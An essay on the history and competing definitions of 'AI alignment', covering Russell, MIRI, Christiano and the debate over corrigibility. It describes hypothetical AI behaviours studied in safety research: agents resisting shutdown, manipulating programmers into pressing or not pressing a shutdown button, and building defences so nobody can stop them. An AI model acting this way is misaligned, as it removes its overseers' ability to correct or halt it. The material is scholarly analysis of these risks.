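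Bensinger gave a fuller account years later, after a brief talk with Yudkowsky. In this version, Russell and MIRI were both looking for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem", and both disliked Bostrom's "control problem". Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began to use it in public. Bensinger told readers to treat this history with some skepticism. He had shown it to his colleague Nate Soares, who skimmed it and replied that it did not quite match his recollections.

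The two accounts leave Russell's exact words uncertain. If he said "the alignment problem", he proposed the name that MIRI adopted. If he said "value alignment", as he did on Edge, then MIRI shortened it and deserves some of the credit for the name. Bensinger's explanation that MIRI preferred "alignment" to "value alignment" fits the second possibility a little better.

The claim that Russell disliked the term "control problem" in 2014 is doubtful, because his slides from January 2015 use the phrase "the problem of control". He may have changed his mind by then, or he might have objected to Bostrom's use of the term rather than to the word "control". Bensinger or Yudkowsky may also have remembered MIRI's dislike of the term and attributed it to Russell as well.

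Other people tell the same story, but probably not independently. Christiano said he thought Russell had originally chosen the word. Another LessWrong member remembered Yudkowsky saying that Russell had named the value alignment problem and that the shorter term came from that name. Yudkowsky credited Russell in his encyclopedia entry only when he revised it, so the credit is a later recollection. The Language Log reader who traced the AI sense to Yudkowsky's circle did not know whether Yudkowsky had thought of the word himself or someone else had suggested it.

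Some evidence from 2014 supports this. Under the LessWrong reprint of Russell's comment, a reader asked whether Russell had personally interacted with MIRI, and someone answered that he had. Russell and MIRI also took up the same word within weeks of each other, which would make sense if they had recently discussed it. But MIRI's drafts had described AI as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the switch, so Russell could have picked up the word from MIRI.

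### Russell's denial

The main evidence against the case that Russell named the problem comes from the same LessWrong discussion. A participant who had just co-hosted an event where Russell spoke reported asking him, and said he replied that he did not coin the name.

Russell's denial deserves weight because he knows better than anyone where he got his words, and people seldom disown credit. But the only source for it is a one-sentence paraphrase by one listener, who did not record the question he had asked. The discussion was about "AI alignment", so he may have asked about that name. Russell could truthfully deny coining "AI alignment", the form that MIRI adopted, even if he was the first to call it "the value alignment problem". Russell may also have been modest, or have thought that describing a goal as "aligned" with something was ordinary English.

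Bensinger's attribution is stronger in some respects. He worked at MIRI, gave the year and the circumstances, and explained why the institute changed the wording, although he did not say whether he was present when Russell made the suggestion. He also credited someone outside his own organisation, which makes the story less likely to be invented. But MIRI had something to gain from it, because a name from a leading Berkeley professor would sound more respectable than one the institute had made up.

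Both reports may be true. Russell may have proposed the word to colleagues without coining it, either because he had heard or read it elsewhere or because it seemed natural to him. This is the most probable account, because it fits his comment on Edge and doesn't require anyone to be badly mistaken. On this account, Russell proposed the word and put "the value alignment problem" into circulation, but may or may not have invented either.

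### His later preference for other names

Some people also count Russell's later vocabulary against him. One LessWrong member argued that he had never used "alignment" consistently, moving from "robustly beneficial AI" and "provably beneficial AI" to "the problem of control", which is in the subtitle of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. These later choices are weak evidence about his usage in 2014. Two of the three terms already appear beside "value alignment" in the January 2015 slides, so he used several names from the start and later changed which he put first. He also kept using "value alignment", writing in an essay for BBVA OpenMind on provably beneficial AI that the most likely source of difficulty was "a failure of value alignment".

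In 2019 Russell said he objected to the word "values". Gardels reproduces the passage in *Human-Compatible AI*. Critics kept asking Russell whose values he planned to put into machines. He replied that he meant "value" in the economist's sense of how desirable something is, which applies to pizza as much as to morality, and that "human preferences" was a better term. He also thought designers should avoid putting values into machines, because they would almost certainly get them wrong. He thought a machine should instead learn what each person prefers and remain unsure that it has got this right. The 2016 paper had ended on nearly the same point, so he had come to think that the phrase misdescribed his proposal. In his reply to Gardels he still referred to colleagues as people "working on alignment".

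### Documents that could settle it

Emails between Russell and MIRI from the autumn of 2014 would be the best evidence. A message in which he proposes the word would confirm Bensinger's account and show whether he wrote "alignment" or "value alignment". If MIRI had sent him a draft containing "reliably aligned" before he first used the word, MIRI would deserve more of the credit. The date of the version of "Of Myths and Moonshine" that he sent to Edge would also show whether he wrote it before MIRI's drafts changed.

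Russell's earlier work is worth searching too. He had already written about the risks of AI in pieces such as "Transcending complacency on superintelligent machines", and the charity evaluator GiveWell had interviewed him. If "value alignment" occurs in his lecture notes or correspondence from before his talks with MIRI, he did not get the phrase from MIRI, and a reference there to Shapiro and Shachter would identify his source. Someone could also ask Russell again, in writing, whether he suggested "alignment" to MIRI and where he first came across "value alignment".

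## The case that MIRI made it the name of a field

MIRI's researchers were still writing "Friendly AI" in their drafts on 23 October 2014, and by 20 November they were writing "aligned AI". Even if Russell suggested the word to them, someone still had to turn it from a description of a machine into the name of a research field. Most of the early documents that use it that way come from MIRI.

### From "Friendly AI" to "aligned"

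MIRI was still using the old name in public on 18 October, when its blog post *New paper* introduced a report called "Corrigibility" as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". The post credited the report to MIRI's "Friendly AI research team" and to Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. The team consisted of Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Soares had left Google that year and became MIRI's executive director in 2015.

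Bensinger gave the October and November dates in the LessWrong discussion, apparently after checking old drafts of MIRI's research agenda. That makes them better evidence than his memory of the conversation with Russell, although he did not publish the drafts.

MIRI announced its finished technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein set out three challenges. Designers must make an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specify beneficial goals formally, and ensure that the agent helps its programmers improve it, since the first version is bound to contain mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

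Unlike Russell on Edge, Soares and Fallenstein put their term in quotation marks and defined it.

The agenda does not keep to this definition, which makes reliability part of being aligned. A few paragraphs later, it says that reliable, error-tolerant designs are beneficial only if "they are aligned with human interests", which makes alignment a matter of the goals alone. It also calls an architecture "alignable" if it would reliably pursue whatever goals it was given. Later researchers disagreed about whether alignment is the whole problem or one part of it, and the agenda's introduction already contains both uses.

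The agenda also uses "alignment" as a noun. Soares and Fallenstein recommended working on issues "relevant to alignment in particular", which ordinary AI research would neglect. That phrase is harder to date than the definition. In the passage that MIRI quoted when it released the agenda, a theoretical understanding is "necessary", but in a copy on MIRI's website it is "important". Someone therefore changed the text, and may have added the noun then. MIRI's *Revisions*, an incomplete list of its substantially edited papers, dates the agenda's second version to June 2015 and a third, with a new title, to July 2016.

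### The claim for the corrigibility paper

Yudkowsky and Soares now date the term earlier. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online resource for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they named corrigibility in "the 2014 paper that also introduced the term 'AI alignment problem'". If they are right, MIRI had published the term by 18 October, about a month before Russell's comment on Edge.

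The text of the paper does not support them. The version of *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) that MIRI hosts, prepared for a January 2015 workshop, uses "aligned" twice and never uses "alignment". It first says that if an agent searches for ways to deceive its programmers, its interests "aren't aligned with the programmers'". It later describes the ideal system as one that is "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations". Both uses are ordinary English. By contrast, the paper introduces "corrigible" in quotation marks in the abstract and defines it at length in the first section.

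It is unlikely that the October 2014 report contained a phrase that its authors cut before the workshop. The abstract in the October announcement matches the workshop paper's word for word. MIRI's list of revised papers does not include "Corrigibility", though this is weak evidence because the list is incomplete. The stronger evidence is that the authors announced the paper as "Friendly AI research" and were still writing "Friendly AI" in their drafts five days later, which they would hardly have done if they had just renamed their subject. A copy of the October report containing the phrase would outweigh this evidence.

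Yudkowsky and Soares more likely mean the December agenda. Soares and Fallenstein worked on both the agenda and "Corrigibility", MIRI released the two within ten weeks of each other, and the agenda lists "Corrigibility" first among its supporting papers. In the LessWrong discussion, a contributor said the agenda was the first MIRI paper to use the term. Bensinger replied with a link to the original text and did not dispute the claim.

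*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a conference paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", also cites the agenda among the earliest uses of the term. It dates the noun phrase "AI alignment" itself to around 2016 and gives three examples, two from MIRI and one by Christiano.

### How "corrigible" got its name

Yudkowsky has misremembered the origin of a term before. When another researcher credited "corrigibility" to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, Yudkowsky objected that he remembered coining it himself after some brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop. He warned, though, that his memory of his own life was unreliable.

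A link to a Facebook thread from May 2014 settled the question. In the thread Miles, after some thought, chose the name "Corrigible Reasoning", defining "corrigible" as "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed". Yudkowsky thanked the person who had found the thread and agreed that Miles had invented the word. He asked only that people distinguish the name from the concept, which MIRI had already been discussing. Five months after the thread, "Corrigibility" described the kind of reasoning wanted and stated, "We refer to reasoning of this type as corrigible."

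The evidence for "corrigible" is a dated message that contains the exact words, and the only person with a rival claim has conceded. The evidence for "alignment" consists only of recollections, some of them Yudkowsky's. His mistake about "corrigible" shows that someone who was there can confidently misremember where a term came from, though it does not show that he is wrong about "alignment".

A similar thread may exist for "alignment". One LessWrong member remembered Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good word for the field before anyone called it alignment, and another member asked for a link. If the thread survives, it might show who proposed "alignment", or at least which words Yudkowsky was considering and when.

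### From a description to a subject

In March 2015 MIRI was still using "aligned" more to describe systems than to name a field. Soares (2015) wrote of AI systems "reliably aligned with human interests" in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

By the end of the year, Soares was using the word for a kind of research. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), he divided the work that people might call "AI safety" into the three kinds in the title. He compared them to what people would need to get someone safely to the Moon if they had learned to fly before they understood calculus or celestial mechanics. They would need a rocket that did not explode, a choice of destination, and the theory for aiming at a moving target in space. Alignment theory is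 the equivalent theory for AI.

Under that scheme, alignment is only one part of AI safety and does not include choosing a goal. This meaning is narrower than the December 2014 definition, which required an aligned system's goals to be beneficial. Krakovna (2016), in *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research*, also treated "AI safety" as the broader term. She listed MIRI's agendas among her technical overviews and described Soares's essay as identifying "three major areas of AI safety research".

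Yudkowsky used the word far more broadly. In May 2016 he gave a talk at Stanford called "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start", a title that doesn't mention values. In his encyclopedia entry, he applies "AI alignment theory" to the whole research field, including the much-debated question of how quickly an AI might gain capability once it passes certain thresholds. Someone could answer that forecasting question without knowing how to align anything. A phrase that covers such questions has become the name of a field, in the way that "astronomy" covers building telescopes.

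The Stanford talk also gave MIRI a standard introduction to the subject, and Soares based a talk at Google on it the next year. In MIRI's transcript, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he calls the Google talk an introduction to "the subfield of alignment research in AI".

In July 2016 MIRI used the word in the title of a second research agenda, this one about the learning systems that most AI researchers were building. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) surveyed eight research areas and asked how designers could keep the behaviour of increasingly autonomous systems "aligned with the interests of the operators". MIRI expected to split its research time about equally between the new agenda and the old one.

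About a week later, MIRI (2016) told its supporters that its primary goal since 2013 had been "to make technical progress on AI alignment". MIRI had not described its work in those words in 2013, and it still had a "Friendly AI research team" well into the autumn of 2014. The work was much the same under either name, so the 2016 description wasn't dishonest. But people tend to apply a new name for their work to earlier years too, and the 2025 claim about the corrigibility paper looks like another example.

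### Why MIRI dropped "value"

Besides the worry that people would mistake learning human values for the whole problem, Bensinger thought "value alignment" was confusing. It can suggest that people and AI systems each have values and that the task is to bring them together. In everyday speech, people associate values with humans more than they do goals or preferences. Yudkowsky had also long used "values" specifically for humanity's true preferences, which a badly built machine would not have.

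The worry about learning values fits what MIRI was working on. Value learning is only one of the six research topics in the December agenda. Soares and Fallenstein called a solution to it "vital", but they gave it about one page, compared with about six for designing agents that reason reliably.

One of Soares and Fallenstein's problems involves no human values. Suppose an agent's only goal is to produce as much diamond as possible, and its designers define diamond exactly, by its atomic structure. The agent's model of the world may not contain atoms. It might be a program that predicts observations, or a quantum model in which nothing corresponds neatly to the atoms in the definition. The designers then need a way to find the diamond in that model, which Soares and Fallenstein call the "ontology identification" problem. An ontology is the set of things that a model or theory treats as real.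 If the designers fail, the agent will pursue something other than diamond.

Learning values also does not remove the difficulty of correcting an agent. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is built to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but is uncertain about what satisfies them. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it that they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being switched off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain only about how to produce satisfaction, and the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction its goal.

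Soares and colleagues studied a small mathematical version of this, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent takes one action, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. The simplest design gives the agent one utility function for its normal work, used if nobody presses the button, and another for shutting down, used if somebody does. If shutting down scores too low, the agent will give up some utility to keep the programmers from pressing the button. If it scores too high, the agent benefits from getting them to press the button, and might deliberately do something harmful to frighten them into doing so.

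A technique of Armstrong's called utility indifference tries to remove both incentives. For each first action a, the designers add a correction to the shutdown score:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The agent now expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. But that score is E[U_N | not pressed; a], so the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

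This has two bad results. If the agent builds other machines, it will not give up even the smallest amount of value to make sure they also obey the button. It may also press the button itself when it gets bad news. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

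The agent would have the same incentives whatever U_N rewards, whether that is making paperclips or curing diseases. The agenda's third challenge assumes that the first version will contain mistakes, and the button is meant for that case, even if an agent with perfectly correct values would not need one.

In his talk at Google, Soares used a more modest goal, saying that even with an arbitrarily large computer, he could not make a smarter-than-human system put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. The machine has to do one small thing and otherwise leave the world alone, which does not require a full account of human values. Yudkowsky's entry reflects the same view, listing value alignment as one of seven design principles, alongside corrigibility and "mild optimization", which Soares explains as formalising the instruction "don't try too hard".

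MIRI took much longer to drop "value" than Bensinger's account suggests. On 4 May 2016, the same month as Yudkowsky's talk on "AI Alignment", MIRI (2016) announced its machine-learning agenda as "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems". On 15 July it used that title for the new agenda again, in a note added to its announcement of the 2014 agenda. *New paper* (2016), the post that released the finished agenda on 27 July, gives the title without "value". Yudkowsky's encyclopedia also has a page on who works full-time in "value alignment theory".

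Either MIRI did not settle the name in 2014, or it did and people kept using both names. The content of the 2016 agenda does suit the shorter title. Taylor and colleagues name two main obstacles: specifying the right kind of objective, and designing systems that avoid unintended harm even when the objective does not quite match what the designer wanted. "Value alignment" describes the first well enough but the second badly.

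### MIRI's share of the credit

Even if the word came from Russell or from ordinary English, MIRI can take credit for defining it in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein explained what an aligned system was and which research might help to build one.

MIRI also deserves credit for widening the term's scope. Without "value", researchers could use "alignment" for work on shutdown buttons, limited tasks and reasoning about machines smarter than their designers, none of which sounds like teaching a machine what people care about. This changed the concept itself, and it is the change for which MIRI's claim is best documented, because the reasons Bensinger later gave match the work in the agendas. It is less clear whether this was an improvement, because dropping "value" also removed the only hint of what a system was supposed to be aligned with and left others free to fill the gap in their own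 ways.

MIRI was open about its connection with Russell. In May 2016 it described its research as a response to his question to AI researchers, "What if we succeed?" In 2017 Soares quoted from Russell's comment on Edge. Neither mention shows where MIRI got the word "alignment", but both make it less likely that MIRI was hiding a debt to him.

MIRI's own documents cannot establish that it named the field for anyone else. MIRI had called its work "Friendly AI" for more than a decade without persuading most AI researchers to do the same. Even people close to MIRI used other words. Krakovna's reading list, which she updated into 2017, gives the name of Christiano's blog as "AI control". MIRI named the field only if researchers elsewhere took the word "alignment" from its papers and talks rather than from Russell's.

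## Three meanings: good outcomes, shared values and helpful intentions

By 2018, people who said they worked on "alignment" could mean at least three things. MIRI's broadest definition covered any technical work that gets good results from powerful AI. Russell wanted machines whose objectives are subordinate to human preferences, and Christiano, then at OpenAI, wanted an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. Much of the research served all three aims, but an AI could count as aligned under one definition and not under another.

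### Good outcomes by any technical means

Yudkowsky defines AI alignment as making advanced AI that produces good outcomes. He deliberately leaves "advanced" and "good" open, describing them as placeholders for complicated ideas that people are still debating, so a researcher can accept the definition without accepting any particular theory of what is good.

Bensinger calls this meaning "outcome alignment". He argues that any narrower target is a substitute for what people want and may turn out not to matter. Researchers who defined the field as giving machines good goals might ignore a technique that prevents disaster in some other way. He also asks who would think about the long-run results of powerful AI if the researchers closest to the subject did not.

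His examples show how much this covers. He includes research into the inner workings of AI systems, even if its only immediate result is that people understand them better. He also includes making an AI that is superhumanly good at nanotechnology but too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators. Another example is limiting an AI that wants to kill people so that it can't succeed and has to cooperate to get anything it wants, though he isn't optimistic about that approach.

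Bensinger described this boundary somewhat differently in two accounts. In one he said that MIRI's meaning included "boxing", or sealing a system off from the world. In the other he said he wouldn't necessarily count work on disconnecting an AI from networks, because that changes the AI's surroundings and not the AI.

Christiano objected that the definition excludes almost nothing. Most people in AI ethics think their work helps AI produce good outcomes, and so do many people who only work on making AI more capable. A system that predicts the world better will usually get better results, so work on prediction would count too. He had assumed Yudkowsky was speaking loosely. A LessWrong member who preferred the broad definition accepted part of this and was willing to include work on predictions that could lead to catastrophe if an AI got them wrong.

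### Objectives that defer to people

Russell's approach rests on three principles from his 2019 book, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain about those preferences, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, blames the problem on a definition of intelligence that AI researchers borrowed from the study of people. Under this definition, people act intelligently when they do what is likely to achieve their objectives. Researchers applied the same standard to machines, so they write down an objective and the machine pursues it. This works for puzzles and board games, but in the real world people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly.

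Russell's best argument is that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a household robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 10. If the robot goes ahead, her expected gain is 2. If it switches itself off, she gains nothing. If it proposes the action and leaves her free to switch it off, she will allow the action only when it is good for her, so her expected gain is 6. With U for the action's value to her, the general rule is:

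E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The robot therefore never does worse by letting her decide, as long as she knows what the action is worth to her and chooses accordingly. A robot that was certain the action was worth 2 would gain nothing by consulting her.

The robot must also be able to learn about her preferences. Russell points out that if it could never get more evidence about them, it could average over the possibilities and treat the result as a fixed objective. In this example, it would give the action a value of 2 and go ahead.

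Russell doesn't regard this as teaching machines ethics. In the passage Gardels reproduces, he argues that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe for humanity, because a real dilemma has good arguments on both sides.

Deferring to human preferences leaves hard questions about whose preferences to serve and when. People's preferences conflict, some are malicious, and many change over time. A machine might also gradually change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell lists these as open research problems within his approach, while Christiano's definition leaves most of them to other fields.

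### Trying to do what the operator wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help H. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect or not realise that H would mind it. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at helping, but no more aligned.

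Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A isn't trying to get oranges, but it is trying to get whatever H wants and is mistaken about what that is, so Christiano counts it as aligned. An aligned AI would also try to judge when to ask, by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be.

He explained his focus on motives most clearly in a 2021 interview with Filan. He compared a misaligned AI to a bad employee, but he thought AI would be harder to manage because machines would eventually do nearly all the important thinking, as if there were ten bad employees for every human. People would have nobody else to give the work to, and the machines could stop them from taking it back.

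Christiano worried less about mistakes by a well-meaning AI, and he thought preventing them would probably require quite different techniques. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar case in a comment on Christiano's talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019), which treats alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects as separate kinds of work. Shah hoped that a powerful AI with the right motives would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, which would make its lapses in competence less dangerous.

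A critic on LessWrong replied that an AI could do great damage while trying to help. It might offer people new and irresistible addictions, or sincerely make moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, corrupting the values it was trying to serve. Christiano's definition treats preventing this as a matter of competence, which the critic thought made the problem sound less urgent. Christiano partly agreed, saying that it was bad to use a definition to rank research and that he shouldn't have given lower urgency as a reason for leaving problems out. He still wanted a name for the narrower problem so that people could discuss it separately.

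He also called his definition "extremely imprecise". It isn't clear what it means for an AI to "try". A system isn't necessarily trying to achieve what its training optimised it for. Natural selection optimised people for reproduction, but that is not what most people are trying to achieve. The definition also doesn't specify why the AI is trying. It might share its operator's values, or it might be cooperating in return for something, in which case it could stop if the arrangement no longer benefits it.

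### Four cases

The definitions give different verdicts on the following cases.

| Case | Outcome alignment (MIRI's broad sense) | Value alignment (Russell) | Intent alignment (Christiano) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI means well but misunderstands | Not aligned if the mistake does serious harm | Aligned if it stays uncertain and accepts correction, but not if it is confidently wrong | Aligned |
| An AI faithfully helps a malicious user | Not aligned, because the outcome is bad | Not aligned, if other people's preferences count | Aligned with that user |
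| A hostile AI is too limited to do harm | A success, if people can get useful work from it | Not aligned | Not aligned |
| An AI acts on good values against its operator's instructions | Aligned if the results are reliably good | Depends on whether it serves people's preferences and still accepts their control | Not aligned, unless it is trying to do what the operator really wants |

Some of these verdicts are inferences, since none of the three camps has ruled on every case.

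If an AI in charge of a city's water supply misread an instruction and poisoned the city, Christiano could call it aligned but incompetent. Yudkowsky would call it a failure because people died, whatever the AI was trying to do. For Russell, it would matter how certain the AI was about what people wanted. An AI that was still unsure would have had a reason to ask before doing anything drastic. If it had instead settled on the wrong objective and resisted correction, it would be the kind of machine he has warned about since 2014.

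Christiano's definition mentions only the operator, so an AI that obeys a poisoner counts as aligned. Russell's simplest model also includes only one human, the owner, so the robot would help her even to commit murder. His verdict changes only when the model includes other people. He told Gardels that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious belief that requires killing, but he still lists the preferences of evil individuals among the unsolved questions. He treats deliberate misuse separately, as a problem of enforcement. His example is a "Dr. Evil" who removes an AI's safety features to take over the world but ends up destroying it, so the AI doesn't serve even its owner.

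Of the three definitions, only the one based on outcomes could count a hostile AI as even partly aligned because it is too weak to do harm. Christiano explicitly excludes putting an AI in a secure box, because alignment in his sense means avoiding the conflict of preferences in the first place. Even under the outcome definition, keeping the AI harmless isn't enough, because good outcomes also require people to get something useful out of it.

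Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes between avoiding, handling and solving the problem. People "avoid" it if they never build superintelligent AI agents. They "handle" it if they build such agents and keep control, but can safely use them only for limited tasks or under severe restrictions. They "solve" it if they build the agents, keep control and can safely get the main benefits. Solving the problem in this sense doesn't require using the AI well, so a totalitarian regime could solve it and then use its AI for terrible purposes.

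### When a helpful AI should disobey

The last case is the hardest, because an instruction isn't always a good guide to what a person wants. If Yudkowsky's Fred asks for one box but the diamond he wants is in another, an AI that gives him the box with the diamond disobeys him. It can still be aligned in Christiano's sense, because it is trying to do what he wants.

Milli and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, study this mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They observe that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In their model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person knows her preferences, θ, and the robot has to infer them from her orders.

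She sometimes makes mistakes. The chance that she orders an action a is proportional to exp(Q(a; θ)/β), where Q measures how good the action is for her and β how erratic she is. When β is close to zero she almost always orders the best action, and when it is very large she chooses almost at random. Milli and colleagues then measure what she gains from the robot's independence:

Δ = E[reward from the robot's choice − reward from her order]

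A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so a robot can do better for her only if it sometimes disobeys. The best robot uses her orders so far to estimate how likely each possible θ is, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot's Δ is never negative, and that it always obeys only if she never makes a mistake. A more erratic person gains more from such a robot in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less informative.

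These results assume that the robot has the right model of her. If its model omits something she cares about, the robot disobeys more often than it should, and she may be better off with one that just follows orders. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient. In the long run, Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently when to obey, but they therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience until the models are better.

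The mathematics doesn't cover an AI that disobeys its operator for other people's sake. If the AI refuses to help the poisoner, it isn't aligned with him in Christiano's sense, even if everyone else is glad it refused. The refusal would count as aligned under the broad outcome definition. But an AI that overrides its operators whenever it thinks it knows better will also do so when its own values are wrong, which is why MIRI also worked on corrigibility.

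### Two identical strawberries

The meaning MIRI gave the term shifted from benefiting humanity towards getting an AI to carry out a specific task. In its December 2014 agenda, MIRI defined an aligned system by the system's beneficial goals, but by July 2016 it was writing about the interests of an AI's operators. Soares (2017) described the subject of his talk at Google as aligning AI "with operators' goals".

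Yudkowsky gave an extreme version of such a task in a conversation with the writer Sam Harris, in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). He thought almost all the difficulty of alignment was present in getting an AI to make two strawberries identical down to the cellular, but not the molecular, level. He chose the task because it is physically possible but would force the AI to invent sophisticated biotechnology. It also raises no deep moral question.

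The hard part is getting the strawberries without causing anything terrible. An AI capable of the task might build other superintelligences to help, or make sure that nobody could shut it down. It might build giant fortresses around the strawberries to make success more certain. Yudkowsky estimated that getting two strawberries on a plate "without destroying the universe" was 90% of the work of alignment, "if not 99%".

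His deeper worry was that designers couldn't give an AI even this goal. Natural selection optimised humans to spread their genes, yet they ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit aim of maximising genetic success. Yudkowsky expected the same of a neural network trained so hard on some task that it became generally intelligent. It would be able to do the task without having it as a goal. If he is right, debates over which moral goal to give an AI are premature, because nobody knows how to give it any particular goal.

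Bensinger attributed the shift to the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. MIRI had once hoped that the first powerful AI could carry out coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for acting on what humanity would want if it knew more. MIRI came to think that AI was advancing too fast for anyone to settle the details of this proposal, and that the successful systems would be harder to understand and direct than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. It concluded that the first powerful AI should do only what was necessary to stop other AIs from destroying the world, which MIRI calls a "pivotal act", and leave larger questions until later. Bensinger's usual example was developing fast computer emulations of human brains, which could work on the rest of the problem.

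The strawberries represent an act of that kind, difficult and concrete but ethically simple. Bensinger wrote that, in practice, MIRI began to use "aligned" to mean something closer to "aimable". This changes the answer in the case of the malicious user, because an AI that people can aim reliably will also work for a tyrant who controls it. Bensinger acknowledged that people could use this level of alignment to do bad things.

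One reader objected that such an AI amounted to a superintelligent weapon for imposing its owners' will on everyone else. Bensinger replied that the acts he had in mind didn't involve physically interfering with anyone. In any case, he had come to prefer international agreements banning dangerous technology.

Others have criticised the example itself. If the AI must copy the strawberry and then do nothing else, an AI with good values would probably fail, because about 1.8 people die every second and it would want to help them. It is also unclear what "nothing else" allows, since the AI has to get the atoms for a new strawberry from somewhere. The objection about good values matters more for MIRI's terminology. An AI that copies the strawberry and then lets people die is perfectly aimable, but it may produce much worse outcomes than one that goes on to save them. An AI can therefore meet either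 standard and fail the other, so "aimable" isn't just a weaker version of the broad definition.

MIRI has kept the older meaning, which defines alignment in terms of good outcomes. Yudkowsky's entry still used that definition when he and other editors last updated it in February 2025. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky fears the effect on idealistic young researchers if "alignment" comes to mean only doing what a particular client wants. They might conclude that serious people try to make AI useful to the powerful, and that wanting it to be good for the world is naive.

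### How the meanings diverged

In Bensinger's account, Russell and MIRI agreed on the word "alignment" in 2014 without realising they meant different things by it. Russell had understood "Friendly AI" as AI with good goals that defer to humans, whereas MIRI meant AI that behaves well, however its designers achieve that. Both carried their old understanding over to the new word. MIRI had wanted a more neutral term partly because "Friendly" made the whole problem sound like instilling good values, so the misunderstanding defeated one purpose of the change. Bensinger says MIRI apparently failed to communicate and coordinate with Russell. He thinks the resulting split influenced the later one between MIRI and Christiano.

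Soares's reaction is a reason for caution. After skimming the account, he said it didn't quite match his memory. He also told Bensinger that he would now divide the subject differently, though the account might be "better than nothing". He didn't say what was wrong, so his doubts could concern the agreement with Russell, MIRI's later change of meaning or both. His disagreement still carries weight because he co-wrote the agenda that introduced MIRI's definition.

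Christiano remembers the origin of his usage differently. He had been writing about "AI control" until 2017, when he exchanged emails with Bensinger and several other people at MIRI. Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" for what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, the one between developers and the AI they build. Christiano reasoned that this problem is solved if the AI tries to do what its principal wants, and he wrote his definition to match. He admits he may have misunderstood Bensinger's intention. If his memory is right, the narrow meaning came at least partly from a suggestion by MIRI, and Russell's influence may have been slight.

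Christiano had earlier used the term more broadly. In *AI alignment topics*, a funding notice from 2017 or before, he used "AI alignment" for building systems that "robustly advance human interests". That is close to the outcome definition, because an AI that tries to help but fails doesn't robustly advance human interests, and neither does one that faithfully serves a poisoner.

Christiano also argued that MIRI's 2014 definition, a system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", was basically the same as his. Both concern what a system pursues, but the word "beneficial" rules out the poisoner's assistant, which Christiano's definition allows. His argument is stronger when applied to the research each definition covers, since he knew of no work MIRI felt strongly about that fell outside his own. After a discussion in April 2018, he and others roughly settled on a compromise that included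 measures such as boxing. It defined alignment as coping with the fact that an AI isn't trying to do what people want, either by changing what it tries to do or by limiting the damage.

### Whether "aligned" implies good intentions

In another LessWrong discussion, a participant objected to using "alignment" for work that merely makes an AI unable to do harm. They found "aligned" an extremely natural word for an AI that has good intentions for their own sake. They argued that other research might help produce such an AI, but that this doesn't make it alignment research, just as nobody uses that term for earning money and donating it, which might also help.

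Bensinger replied that English already has clearer words for good intentions, such as "benevolent" and "well-intentioned". To him, an "aligned person" suggests someone who will behave in the right ways more than someone who wishes him well. Describing Russia and China as aligned concerns their circumstances and capabilities as well as their intentions, and doesn't imply that either cares about the other as much as itself. Engineers also align parts that have no intentions. He concluded that nobody could have known from the word "alignment" alone that it had to be about an AI's goals, and thought the narrower meaning spread because Russell and Christiano promoted it.

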